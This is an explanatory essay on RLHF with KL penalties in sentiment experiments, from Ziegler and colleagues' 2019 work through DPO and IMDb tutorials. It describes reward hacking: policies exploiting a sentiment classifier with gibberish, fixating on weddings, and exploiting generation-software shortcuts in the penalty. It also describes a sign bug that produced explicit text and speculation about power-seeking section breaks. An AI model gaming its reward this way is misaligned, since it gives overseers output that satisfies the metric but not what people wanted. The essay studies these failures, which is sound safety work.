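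Quadrupling the number of choices made no clear difference. With 1,024 excerpts, chance can move a result near 50% by about three percentage points either way, and every result in the last two rows falls within that range. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that even 2,500 choices gave good results for sentiment. They published no error bars because they had not measured how much the results varied between training runs, which they expected to be the largest source of variation.

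A reward model trained only on the reference model's writing may score the policy's writing inaccurately once the policy has changed. *Online* collection, in which labelers keep judging new samples from the policy during training, was meant to prevent this. In the online runs, the team retrained the reward model 19 times. This helped in the same paper's summarization experiments but not with either style, perhaps partly because the low divergence targets kept the policy's writing fairly close to the text the reward model was trained on.

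The 5,000 choices may have been enough here, when the simulation needed at least 20,000, because the two experiments measured success differently. The simulation measured how closely a policy could match the highest classifier score that direct training reached, so a small shortfall would show up in the curves. The human evaluation measured only which of two models people preferred. Two policies could differ slightly in how well they optimized the labelers' standard and still split the votes evenly. The models also differed in size.

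### Disagreement among labelers

Positive tone turned out to be a matter on which people often disagreed. When two labelers looked at the same four continuations, they chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Two of the researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed 44% of the time. (The main text gives 38% for researchers and labelers, apparently confusing the two figures.)

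A simple model gives a rough estimate of how noisy the labels were. Suppose every set of four has one favourite, and labelers who miss it choose at random among the other three. An agreement rate of 38% would then mean each labeler picked the favourite only about 56% of the time.

Training can still work with labels like these because the reward model learns from thousands of them. Individual mistakes partly cancel out, while preferences that many labelers share remain. The four continuations in the training data came from the same model and were often similar, whereas in the final evaluation labelers compared models that wrote quite differently. The majority vote then removed some of the remaining noise.

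Mistakes that labelers share do not cancel out, however. If most labelers use the same shortcut, the reward model learns it, and labelers who use it in the final evaluation will approve of the result. The models were judged by the same workforce that had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a policy has learned to satisfy the labelers, but not that the labelers' choices reflect what the researchers wanted. The 88% result is good evidence that the training worked as designed, but weaker evidence that other readers would find the continuations happier.

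### The classifier's score against human choices

The experiments compared a policy trained on 5,000 human choices with one rewarded by a sentiment classifier trained on reviews. Both policies learned under a KL penalty and wrote readable English, but people preferred the one trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts. The penalty had prevented gibberish, but it could not make the review classifier a good measure of happiness in fiction, and the human choices provided a better one.

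The paper's appendix shows three random continuations from each model for each of three excerpts. (The caption calls the human-trained model the descriptiveness model, which must be another slip, since the table is about sentiment.) In one excerpt, a character called Quinn mentions having a great story about a local politician. The classifier-trained model continued once with "I thought it was a great story" and once with "I love that story. You should read it again." Both would fit into a book review. The human-trained model instead described the politician as "a good man, with a great smile, a great sense of humor".

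Another excerpt places two characters, Ailia and Gunnar, in a tense scene. The reference model continued it with an argument about whether to fight. One continuation from the classifier-trained policy was "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which is very positive but out of place in the scene. In the human-trained policy's continuation, Gunnar smiled at Ailia, with eyes "filled with contentment".

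These differences match what each reward measured. The classifier had learned to recognize whether a customer liked a product, which customers usually say directly, with phrases such as "I love this". A scene in a novel can be happy without anyone evaluating anything. The labelers' instructions covered such scenes by including the characters, the narrator and the events, none of which the review ratings recorded.

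The classifier-trained policy was also less reliable than the human-trained one. In a third excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In one of the classifier-trained policy's continuations, a boy reports that a friend has been kidnapped. In all three continuations from the human-trained policy, the officer greets the visitors with a smile.

Someone smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of the human-trained policy's nine continuations, compared with two of the classifier-trained policy's and none of the reference model's. Nine samples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the human-trained policy had its own formula. A smile is an easy way to make a short continuation happier than three alternatives. Labelers judged continuations for one excerpt at a time, so nothing in their task discouraged the policy from reusing the same device across excerpts.

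The 77% figure is an imperfect comparison of the two rewards. The labelers came from the same workforce whose choices had trained one of the two models, which gave that model an advantage. The paper also doesn't report how far the classifier-trained policy in this comparison diverged from the reference model, so the two models may not have diverged equally.

An indirect estimate suggests that the review classifier did push the fiction in the direction people wanted, as long as the penalty kept the policy from following the classifier's score too far. Labelers did not compare the classifier-trained policy directly with the reference model, but they compared each with the same human-trained policy. The classifier-trained policy won 23% of the time and the reference model 12%. If preferences between models follow the same kind of formula as the reward model's choice probabilities, people would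 have preferred the classifier-trained policy to the reference model roughly 69% of the time.

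## Degenerate outputs: gibberish, weddings and explicit text

The review classifier was a crude but usable guide to happy fiction when the KL penalty was in place, but the policy wrote nonsense without the penalty. Two other models that OpenAI's researchers trained for positive text wrote fluent English but failed in stranger ways. One steered every story towards a wedding party, and the other answered every prompt with sexually explicit material.

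### One string for every prompt

In their appendix, Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from the run without a KL penalty, with two continuations for each of three book excerpts. In one excerpt a woman reflects on why she will always love a man, and in another a character called Palmer rolls her eyes at someone's outfit. In the third, somebody wonders whether a man was really aboard an aircraft that exploded. The reference model continued that excerpt with guesses about where he might have been instead. The trained policy wrote the same thing in all six continuations: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at each end.

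The classifier scored the excerpt and the continuation together, so the string had to offset any negative sentiment in the excerpt, including the exploding aircraft. The average score was still about +8.0.

The classifier had learned only from customers' reviews, which did not determine what score a string like this one should get. It still produces a score for any input, and this one was very high. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" may be more common in praise than in complaints, since customers like products that assemble easily, so a text made up almost entirely of such words could get an extreme score. This is a guess, because Ziegler and colleagues did not analyze the classifier, but whatever the explanation, the 99.97% score is not evidence that the string is happy.

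A classifier can be accurate on nearly everything people write and still fail in this way, because the text it scores during reinforcement learning isn't typical. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every available increase in reward. If the classifier overrates one string in a billion, the error will hardly ever affect a real review, but a policy can still reach that string in small steps if each step raises the score a little. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for the KL penalty, which stops the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward.

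If a reward model is trained on human choices, collecting new labels as the language model trains can correct such errors, because labelers can reject nonsense when it appears. The review classifier stayed fixed throughout training, so its errors could not be corrected this way.

### Variety without likely language

The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many continuations. They set a target of 30 nats. The samples became more varied but were still gibberish. One began "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam!", another mentioned a Chloe, and all six contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0.

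An entropy bonus is only one of the two terms in the KL penalty. It leaves out the term that favours text with high probability under the reference model, so it doesn't favour English over noise.

Gibberish can also meet an entropy target very easily. Suppose a policy chooses each of its 24 tokens at random from a list of just four words. Its entropy is

24 × ln 4 ≈ 33 nats,

which already exceeds the target. The policy can write more than 10<sup>14</sup> different strings, none of which makes sense.

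The full KL penalty would still rule this policy out. Assume, as in the earlier example of a fixed string, that the reference model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a thousand. The fixed string had a divergence of about 166 nats. Choosing among four words at each position lowers it to

24 × ln(1000 / 4) ≈ 133 nats.

The variety reduces the policy's KL divergence by 33 nats, but the divergence remains far above the 8 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted in their sentiment experiments.

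The two runs scored the same. If +8.0 had depended on a single string, forcing the policy to vary its output should have lowered the average, so the classifier must have overrated many nonsense strings. A rule against any particular string, like the one Jaques and colleagues added against long carbon chains, would therefore probably have led the policy to exploit a different string.

### The wedding parties

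A policy can also overoptimize a sentiment reward while still writing grammatical text. The best-known example comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by Janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post is mainly about the repetitive answers of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, but it includes a story Janus heard from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper.

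According to this account, while Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally overoptimized a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but in at least one case the model ended the story it had been given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

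The evidence for this is second-hand. Janus presented it as an anecdote, introduced with the words "something like this". No paper documents the model, and OpenAI has not published samples from it. Christiano told Janus that the prompts came only from a fiction dataset, so "whatever the prompt" refers only to passages of fiction. As far as Christiano knew, nobody at OpenAI investigated the section breaks further.

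The anecdote also leaves out the size of the model, the source of the reward model's training data and the strength of the KL penalty, if there was one. The continuations in the published experiments were only 24 tokens long, which leaves little room to end one story and start another. The wedding model probably didn't come from one of those runs, unless someone generated longer samples from it than usual. Christiano was in a good position to know what happened, so the basic anecdote is credible, but it doesn't show how often the model behaved this way or how much training it took.

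A milder case is the 2019 paper's human-trained policy, whose samples contain many smiles. Each continuation is fluent and fits its excerpt, and the repetition becomes obvious only when one reads several together.

### Why weddings?

In a comment on Janus's post, Christiano suggested an explanation for the weddings. The sentiment reward came from a weak predictor, which was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then get the highest score however the story began. Christiano contrasted this with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to do what the user asked, so different prompts had different best answers.

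Suppose the reward model gives continuations about weddings an average score of 3.0, those about family reunions 2.5 and those about recovering from illness 2.4. Few readers would care about these differences, but a policy trained hard enough will write about weddings almost every time. The reward model also scores each continuation separately, so the thousandth wedding scores as high as the first.

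The classifier scored the gibberish wrongly even as a single text, since no reader would call "easily easily easily" a happy continuation. A wedding party, however, is a happy event, and a labeler who saw one such continuation might well choose it as the most positive of four. The problem with the weddings is in the outputs as a whole, which a reward for single texts does not measure.

The KL penalty also has far less effect on this kind of fixation. Suppose the reference model would bring a wedding into one continuation in 500. A policy that always writes about a wedding, but otherwise chooses its words as the reference model would in those cases, has a divergence of

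ln 500 ≈ 6.2 nats.

That is below the 10-nat target in the human sentiment experiment, whereas the varied gibberish came to about 133 nats. A 10-nat limit would allow a model to fixate completely on any subject that appears in more than one in about 22,000 of the reference model's continuations. Weddings are probably more common than that in fiction. If the prompts and the reference model came from BookCorpus, as in the published experiments, about a quarter of the books were romances.

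Fluent output is weak evidence that the KL penalty is strong enough. A policy can stay close to the reference model in grammar, vocabulary and even the transitions between sentences, while writing about very few topics.

### The section break

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by Janus, uses *attractor* to mean an outcome that a model's text keeps returning to even after someone changes part of it. Text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while every story from the positive-sentiment model seemed to lead to a wedding party. From this, Janus speculated that training first produces several separate attractors, which merge into one as optimization continues.

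Christiano's explanation accounts for the same contrast without assuming that attractors merge. A policy will have a single attractor if one subject has the highest reward for every prompt, and many if the best answer depends on the prompt. To find out whether attractors merge, someone would have to compare checkpoints from different points in one policy's training, rather than two models trained on different rewards.

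Janus also thought the section break might be an example of "instrumentally convergent power-seeking". This is the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or keeping their options open. A section break frees the next sentence from the constraints of the story so far, and in that sense it opens up more possible endings. Janus predicted that the model would use section breaks more often if it were optimized further, and also when the story offered no short, plausible route to a wedding.

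There is a simpler explanation, at least if the run used a KL penalty. Take a story about a shipwreck, with some invented probabilities. The reference model might turn directly from the wreck to a wedding once in a million continuations, so always making that turn would add about 13.8 nats. It might insert a section break at this point once in 100 continuations, and open the next scene at a wedding once in 500. Always taking this route would add only

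ln 100 + ln 500 ≈ 4.6 + 6.2 = 10.8 nats.

Both routes lead to the same reward, but the section break has the smaller penalty because novels contain many section breaks and the scene after one can be about almost anything. PPO reinforces any tokens that lead to more reward than predicted, including section breaks, so it can produce this behaviour even if the model has no general tendency to keep its options open.

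This explanation also predicts more section breaks in stories that are far from any wedding, so testing Janus's first prediction would not distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would be whether the policy opens up new possibilities even when doing so brings it no closer to a high reward. Nobody has reported such a test. Only one or a few section breaks have been observed, so there is little reason to prefer the more elaborate explanation, which Janus also described only as a possibility.

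### A reversed sign

The third failure began with a programming error. Ziegler and colleagues report that a refactor, a reorganization of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally produce incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the prompt.

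The paper does not print the faulty code, and its short description is easy to misread. The intended objective was

r − β KL.

If the bug had simply reversed each of these terms once, the objective would have become −r + β KL. That rewards drift, and training would have produced gibberish. Since the output was fluent, the penalty must have changed sign twice:

1. One reversal affected the penalty alone, which gave r + β KL.
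2. The other affected the whole expression, which gave −r − β KL.

The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, but the reward changed sign only once.

The table shows the effect on four invented continuations, with β set to 0.15. The penalty is β times the value in the drift column.

| Continuation | r | Drift (nats) | Intended: r − β × drift | Everything reversed: −r + β × drift | Actual bug: −r − β × drift |
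|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy sentence | +2 | 10 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | −3 | 10 | −4.5 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 160 | −24 | +24 | −24 |

The happy sentence scores highest under the intended objective. If the whole objective is reversed, gibberish scores highest by a wide margin because drift is now rewarded. Under the actual bug, gibberish scores as badly as it did originally, and the explicit sentence scores highest.

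Trained for the opposite of "positive and happy", the model produced sexually explicit text rather than the misery one might expect. The labelers had instructions to treat explicit text as strongly negative, so a reward model trained on their judgments would give it some of the lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest.

The instructions also covered other offensive content, and the paper doesn't explain why the model produced sexual text in particular. The reference model may have contributed. If it was trained on BookCorpus, which contains many self-published romances, it probably gave explicit scenes a higher probability than most other offensive text, so they incurred a smaller KL penalty.

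Ziegler and colleagues write that the instructions told people to give explicit text "very low ratings". Labelers gave ratings only in an earlier version of the experiment, so the bug may date from that stage, though they don't say when it happened. Choices between continuations could have led to the same result, because a reward model gives low scores to text that labelers consistently reject.

### Fluency and aims

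In this case, the reward model seems to have represented the labelers' dislike of explicit text quite accurately, but the code trained the policy to produce what they disliked. A more accurate reward model would therefore have made the output worse. This differs from the gibberish policy's failure, which was reward hacking in the usual sense because the policy exploited the difference between a classifier's score and what people meant by a positive text.

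The KL penalty worked normally throughout. The faulty objective, −r − β KL, is the usual objective with −r as the reward, and the penalty is the same whether the reward favours happy text or its opposite. The penalty keeps the policy close to what the reference model might write, which includes much that nobody would want from a finished system. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", and it was more harmful than gibberish would have been, partly because the penalty had kept it readable.

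Measuring the policy's divergence from the reference model would not have exposed the error either, because a policy that writes explicit scenes can diverge by the same amount as one that writes happy scenes. Someone who read a few samples would have noticed the error at once.

Labelers were probably reading the model's outputs during training. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line when they notice a fault, could have prevented it by letting any labeler halt the training. That suggestion makes sense only if labelers were seeing samples during the run. They could mark samples as bad, but their marks were used to train the reward model, whose output the code then reversed. They had no separate way to report that the whole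 run had gone wrong.

### The sign error in retellings

Ziegler and colleagues' account is one paragraph long, and OpenAI repeated it almost word for word when it announced the paper, so the two accounts are not independent. Many people will know the story from a more dramatic version, Rational Animations' animated video *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024). Jai wrote the script, and Writer reworked it and posted the video online.

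The script opens with one OpenAI researcher making "a typo", and later shows this person changing the code one night before going home. The paper mentions a refactor, but not who did it or at what time of day. The only detail of that night taken from the paper is that the researchers were asleep. The script acknowledges that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, and calls a deleted minus sign only "plausible". The video's summary omits this caution and says the incident was caused by flipping "a single minus sign".

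The script describes the mechanism more explicitly than the paper does. It represents the reward model as a "Values Coach" and the reference model as a "Coherence Coach", and combines them in a "Megacoach". The error reverses the sign of both the Coherence Coach and the Megacoach, so the preference for coherent text is reversed twice and stays intact, while the human values are reversed once. This account is a reconstruction, but it agrees with the algebra above and with the fluent output.

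The video is less accurate about the researchers' aim. The labelers were choosing happy continuations for passages of fiction, and the rule about explicit content was one line in their instructions for that task. Rational Animations instead describes the researchers as training GPT-2 "to be as helpful and ethical as possible", and its script presents the labelers' guidelines as an approximation of OpenAI's values. The incident shows how a reversed reward can train a model to produce the content a rule was meant to discourage, but the researchers were not trying to give the model a general set of ethics.

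The video's example of gibberish, "yes happily please kind thank for doggo apple helping pie", is also invented. It conveys the basic idea by stringing together pleasant words without forming a sentence. Apart from its exclamation marks, the real string, "These These These sound flowed", contains hardly anything that suggests happiness to a human reader, so it better illustrates how far a classifier's score can depart from what people mean by positive.

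Writer classifies the incident as "outer misalignment", in which training optimizes for the wrong thing because people failed to specify correctly what they wanted. The term fits if the specification includes the code, which set the wrong objective, but fits less well if the specification means the instructions to labelers, which were clear about explicit text. The distinction affects the remedy, because better instructions or more human choices would help with a reward model that overrates weddings, while a reversed sign requires software tests and someone who can stop the run.

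The script ends with the question of what would happen if a similar mistake affected a much more capable system outside a laboratory. A reader who commented on *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* replied that the harm in this case amounted to "some annoyed content moderators". The original paper doesn't record how the labelers felt.

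## How the KL penalty works, with tests on film reviews

The KL penalty kept the explicit text fluent. According to the earlier arithmetic, it would block gibberish but do little to stop a fixation on weddings. All of this follows from one formula for the best possible policy given any reward, reference model and β. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula in a single line. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it step by step, using only the definition of KL divergence.

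### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ],

which is the average reward minus β times the divergence. Now build a new distribution, π*. Multiply each continuation's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

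Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β ln Z.

Putting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy, and its score is β ln Z.

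The reward appears in the formula only as r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 means little without the scale of the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor.

For two continuations a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

Continuations with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference model. π* gives a text zero probability only if the reference model does. As β grows, π* approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the exponential increasingly favours higher rewards, until nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring text, and training on reward alone corresponds to this limit.

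### Plain stories, weddings and gibberish

Suppose a reference model can continue a story in only three ways. It writes a plain continuation with probability 0.9, a wedding with probability 0.1 and one particular string of gibberish with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>. A faulty sentiment model assigns them rewards of 0, 3 and 8, respectively. The table shows the best policy for three values of β.

| β | Plain | Wedding | Gibberish | Average reward | KL (nats) |
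|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.006% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | almost 100% | 8.0 | 27.6 |

At β = 1, the wedding continuation has a weight of 0.1 × e<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.01, compared with 0.9 for the plain continuation. The gibberish is multiplied by a larger factor, e<sup>8</sup> or about 2,981, but its original probability is so low that it still appears only once in a billion continuations.

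Moving the policy further from this point would not raise its average penalized reward, because all three continuations now have the same penalized reward of 1.07, which is β ln Z. The wedding's reward of 3 falls by 1.93 because the wedding has become about seven times as likely. The plain continuation's reward rises by 1.07 because it has become rarer, and the gibberish's reward falls by 6.93.

Wedding continuations become more common than plain ones once β falls below about 1.37, and gibberish becomes more common than weddings only below about 0.20. Between those values, weddings dominate and gibberish stays in the minority. Always writing about weddings gives a KL divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with 27.6 nats for always writing gibberish.

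The change from one failure to the other is also abrupt. Gibberish makes up about one in 200 continuations at β = 0.25 and nearly all of them at β = 0.1. Someone who lowered β in steps and read a few dozen samples each time could easily miss the early cases of gibberish.

A KL target doesn't remove this danger, because it applies to an average. Suppose the adaptive controller from 2019 had a target of 10 nats in this example. Writing only about weddings gives a divergence of at most 2.3 nats, so the controller would keep lowering β until the best policy wrote gibberish about a third of the time. A real model can diverge by 10 nats in many other ways, but its average can also combine many ordinary texts with a few extremely improbable ones.

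The formula describes only the policy that perfect training would reach. In practice, a policy learns from its own samples, and in 2 million episodes it would almost certainly never produce a string with a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> unless smaller steps first made that string more likely. This evidently happened in the unpenalized runs of 2019.

### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave the KL penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy in the range where the reward is valid, and defines part of the style tasks.

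The entropy bonus preserves variety among texts with similar rewards. Suppose one happy ending scores 3.0 and another 3.1. A policy trained on reward alone would eventually write only the second, whereas with the penalty at β = 1, the odds of writing the second rather than the first would rise by a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.1.

The KL penalty also protects against errors in the reward. A reward that is too high by E multiplies a text's weight by e<sup>E/β</sup>, which does little harm if the text is rare enough to begin with. This protection assumes that large errors occur only in very improbable texts, and it weakens if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not so rare.

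The third purpose comes from the factor ρ in the formula, which is the reference model. Because the labelers judged only style, the reference model also defines part of the policy's task, and a poor reference model makes that task worse.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, observed this in a set of seven text-generation tasks. One task was to write a sensible sentence containing several given words. The pretrained model was bad at this, and the penalty pulled the policy towards that model's nonsensical output. The policy learned to repeat parts of the input. Training the reference model on human-written examples beforehand reduced the problem.

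### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs given evidence. One starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior, the revised distribution.

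This is easiest to see when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Let p(y) be a classifier's probability that text y is positive, let r(y) = ln p(y), and set β to 1. Then exp(r) is simply p(y), and

π*(y) = ρ(y) p(y) / P,

where P is the average of p(y) over the reference model's texts. This is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that the text is positive. If P is 0.5, no text can become more than twice as likely, so gibberish with a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> stays below 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> however confident the classifier is.

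The log odds used in 2019 are riskier because they have no such cap. A score of +8 multiplies a text's weight by 2,981 even at β = 1. The two rewards rank all texts in the same order, but they lead to different policies under the penalty.

Lowering β makes the evidence count for more. With the log probability as the reward, a β of 0.1 raises p(y) to the tenth power, as if ten independent observers had each reported that the text was positive. A text with p = 0.5 then keeps about a thousandth of its weight, and one with p = 0.99 keeps about 90%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same comparison. A strong penalty produces a modest update, while at the other extreme the update is the same as if the observation were certainly true.

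In statistics, maximizing J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*) is called *variational inference*, which means finding the closest available approximation to a posterior, as measured by this divergence. A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly, so training moves it toward the nearest policy it can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result again for AI agents, with π* as a distribution over whole episodes instead of single texts.

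Korbak and colleagues find this reading useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Either step can fail on its own. In the worked example at β = 0.1, the target itself is gibberish, so a better training algorithm would only produce gibberish more reliably. The 2019 policies that still scored well below the estimated optimum after 2 million episodes had not reached their target.

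Ziegler and colleagues made that estimate directly from the formula. They drew many continuations from the reference model and took the average of their rewards, weighting each by exp(r/β). This works only for small divergences. At 10 nats, the best policy typically writes mostly texts that are about 22,000 times as likely under it as under the reference model, so finding even a few of them takes tens of thousands of samples per prompt. In the worked example at β = 0.1, it would take about a trillion.

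Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximizing reward without the divergence term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because of the divergence term, not because it maximizes reward.

That is a good argument for keeping the KL term, but the reward is still just as important. Both descriptions apply to the same objective and have the same optimum, and if the classifier is mistaken, a Bayesian update on its scores makes the model confidently wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

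It also did not explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, a pattern Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022. The formula produces such a curve in one simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best average reward at a divergence of K nats is √(2K) above the starting average. That is 2 points at 2 nats and 4 points at 8 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. But this result holds for optimal policies, while Bai and colleagues observed policies still in training.

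### Other ways to reach a target distribution

If the aim is to match a distribution, the target doesn't have to come from a reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target keeps the reference model's probabilities for clean texts, sets all others to zero and rescales. (The paper's definition accidentally does the reverse and keeps only the texts with swear words.) A program can sample from this target without retraining the model by discarding every text that contains a swear word and drawing again. This is slow if acceptable texts are rare, but it cannot drift into gibberish, because the accepted texts all come from the reference model, in their original proportions relative to one another.

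*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compares the KL penalty with *distributional policy gradients*, a method that trains the policy π towards an explicit target π*. This method minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*, π), which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any text that the target can produce.

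The update for each sample depends on the ratio of its target weight to its current probability. In the worked example at β = 1, the wedding's weight is 2.01 and Z is 2.91. When the policy writes weddings 50% of the time, the ratio is 2.01 / 0.5 = 4.02, which is more than Z, so the update makes weddings more likely. At 90%, the ratio is 2.23, which is less than Z, so the update makes them less likely. At the target of 69%, the ratio equals Z and the probability stays the same. Subtracting Z as a baseline was the paper's own addition, and it made training more stable.

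The more important difference is that the target can set requirements for the texts as a whole, such as that half of them mention women. A reward for single texts can't express this, because whether one more text about a man is acceptable depends on all the others. A limit on weddings is the same kind of requirement and would address the fixation directly, whereas the KL penalty only discourages it. However, someone has to think of the requirement in advance, and a developer who had never heard of the wedding parties would have had little reason to limit them.

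### Preferences without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove a stage of training. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), starts from the rearranged version, in which the reward is β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) plus β ln Z. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible continuation. But people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it cancels.

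The researchers could therefore write the probability that a person prefers one continuation to another using only the policy and the reference model. Suppose a labeler preferred continuation w to continuation l. DPO minimizes

−ln σ( β ln( π(w)/ρ(w) ) − β ln( π(l)/ρ(l) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns a difference in reward into a probability. This has the same form as the training loss of a reward model, with β ln(π/ρ) in place of the reward. The paper's subtitle accordingly calls a language model "secretly a reward model". There is no separate reward network, and the policy does not have to generate any text during training.

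At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The bracket has to reach 2 for the model to predict the labeler's choice with 88% confidence. That requires the two logarithms to differ by 2 nats at β = 1 and by 20 nats at β = 0.1, the paper's usual setting. A smaller β therefore takes the policy further from the reference model, as it does under the explicit penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the KL constraint implicit because DPO has no penalty term but measures every change relative to the reference model.

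Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones without using a reference model. When asked to summarize a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote "girl when when when" and kept repeating "when". The method had no reward to exploit, so this gibberish did not come from exploiting a classifier. The researchers blamed the unconstrained minimization of log probability, which can fall without limit.

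### The film-review example

Most later experiments with sentiment rewards used film reviews. The IMDb dataset contains 50,000 of them, each labelled positive or negative. The model continues a review from its opening, and a sentiment classifier provides the reward. Anyone with a single GPU can repeat the experiment in a few hours.

The best-known version is a tutorial for TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library. According to Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, its settings come mostly from the 2019 paper. The shared settings include the learning rate, four passes over each batch and a KL target of 6 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues had used for descriptive writing. But the tutorial trains on 20,000 episodes instead of 2 million, in batches of 256 instead of 1,024. It also starts from the smallest GPT-2, already fine-tuned on film reviews, and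 generates continuations of at most 15 tokens.

The tutorial uses the classifier's raw score for the positive class as the reward, rather than the log odds, which are the positive score minus the negative score. For example, "This movie was really good!!" scores 2.56 for positive and −2.29 for negative, so its reward is 2.56, while its log odds are 4.85. After about two hours of training, the average reward on 16 test prompts rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48, so a typical continuation scored nearly as high as that sentence.

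Hugging Face adds that the run had probably not yet reached its KL target. The small number of episodes may have limited the drift more than the penalty did, so the example is a weak test of the penalty, though it shows that the method works with little training.

A policy can exploit the penalty as well as the reward. *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a Weights & Biases report on the same experiment, mentions that during development PPO exploited shortcuts in the software that generated the text. The report does not explain how, but the penalty's formula suggests a way. The average of ln(π/ρ) is certain to be zero or more only if the samples come from π. Software that forbids certain tokens breaks this condition, so the average can become negative.

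Suppose the program enforces a minimum length by blocking the token that ends a text. The policy has no information about the block, but it could still benefit by putting 90% of its probability on that token. Every other token would then have about a tenth of its usual probability, and each would contribute −2.3 nats to the measured divergence. Over 10 tokens, with the tutorial's starting β of 0.2, the penalty would become a bonus of 4.6, which is more than the reward for a glowing review. The published tutorial turns off the minimum length and the other filters.

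### With and without the penalty

For the direct comparison, Ramamurthy and colleagues used PPO to train a small GPT-2 to continue a film review, given up to 64 tokens of it, with 48 new tokens. They scored the sentiment from 0 to 1 and measured naturalness by *perplexity*, which expresses how hard text is to predict as a number of equally likely choices per token, so lower is better. Three people also rated each of 100 continuations per model.

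| | Before training | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, by classifier | 0.489 | 0.602 | 0.838 |
| Perplexity | 32.2 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Word pairs occurring only once | 47,620 | 45,158 | 31,181 |
| Sentiment, by people | 3.10 | 3.58 | 4.36 |
| Coherence, by people | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.16 |

The penalty preserved most of the model's variety and nearly all of its coherence, but it prevented about two-thirds of the possible gain in sentiment. People agreed with the classifier, finding the texts from the unpenalized policy much more positive than the others and only moderately less coherent.

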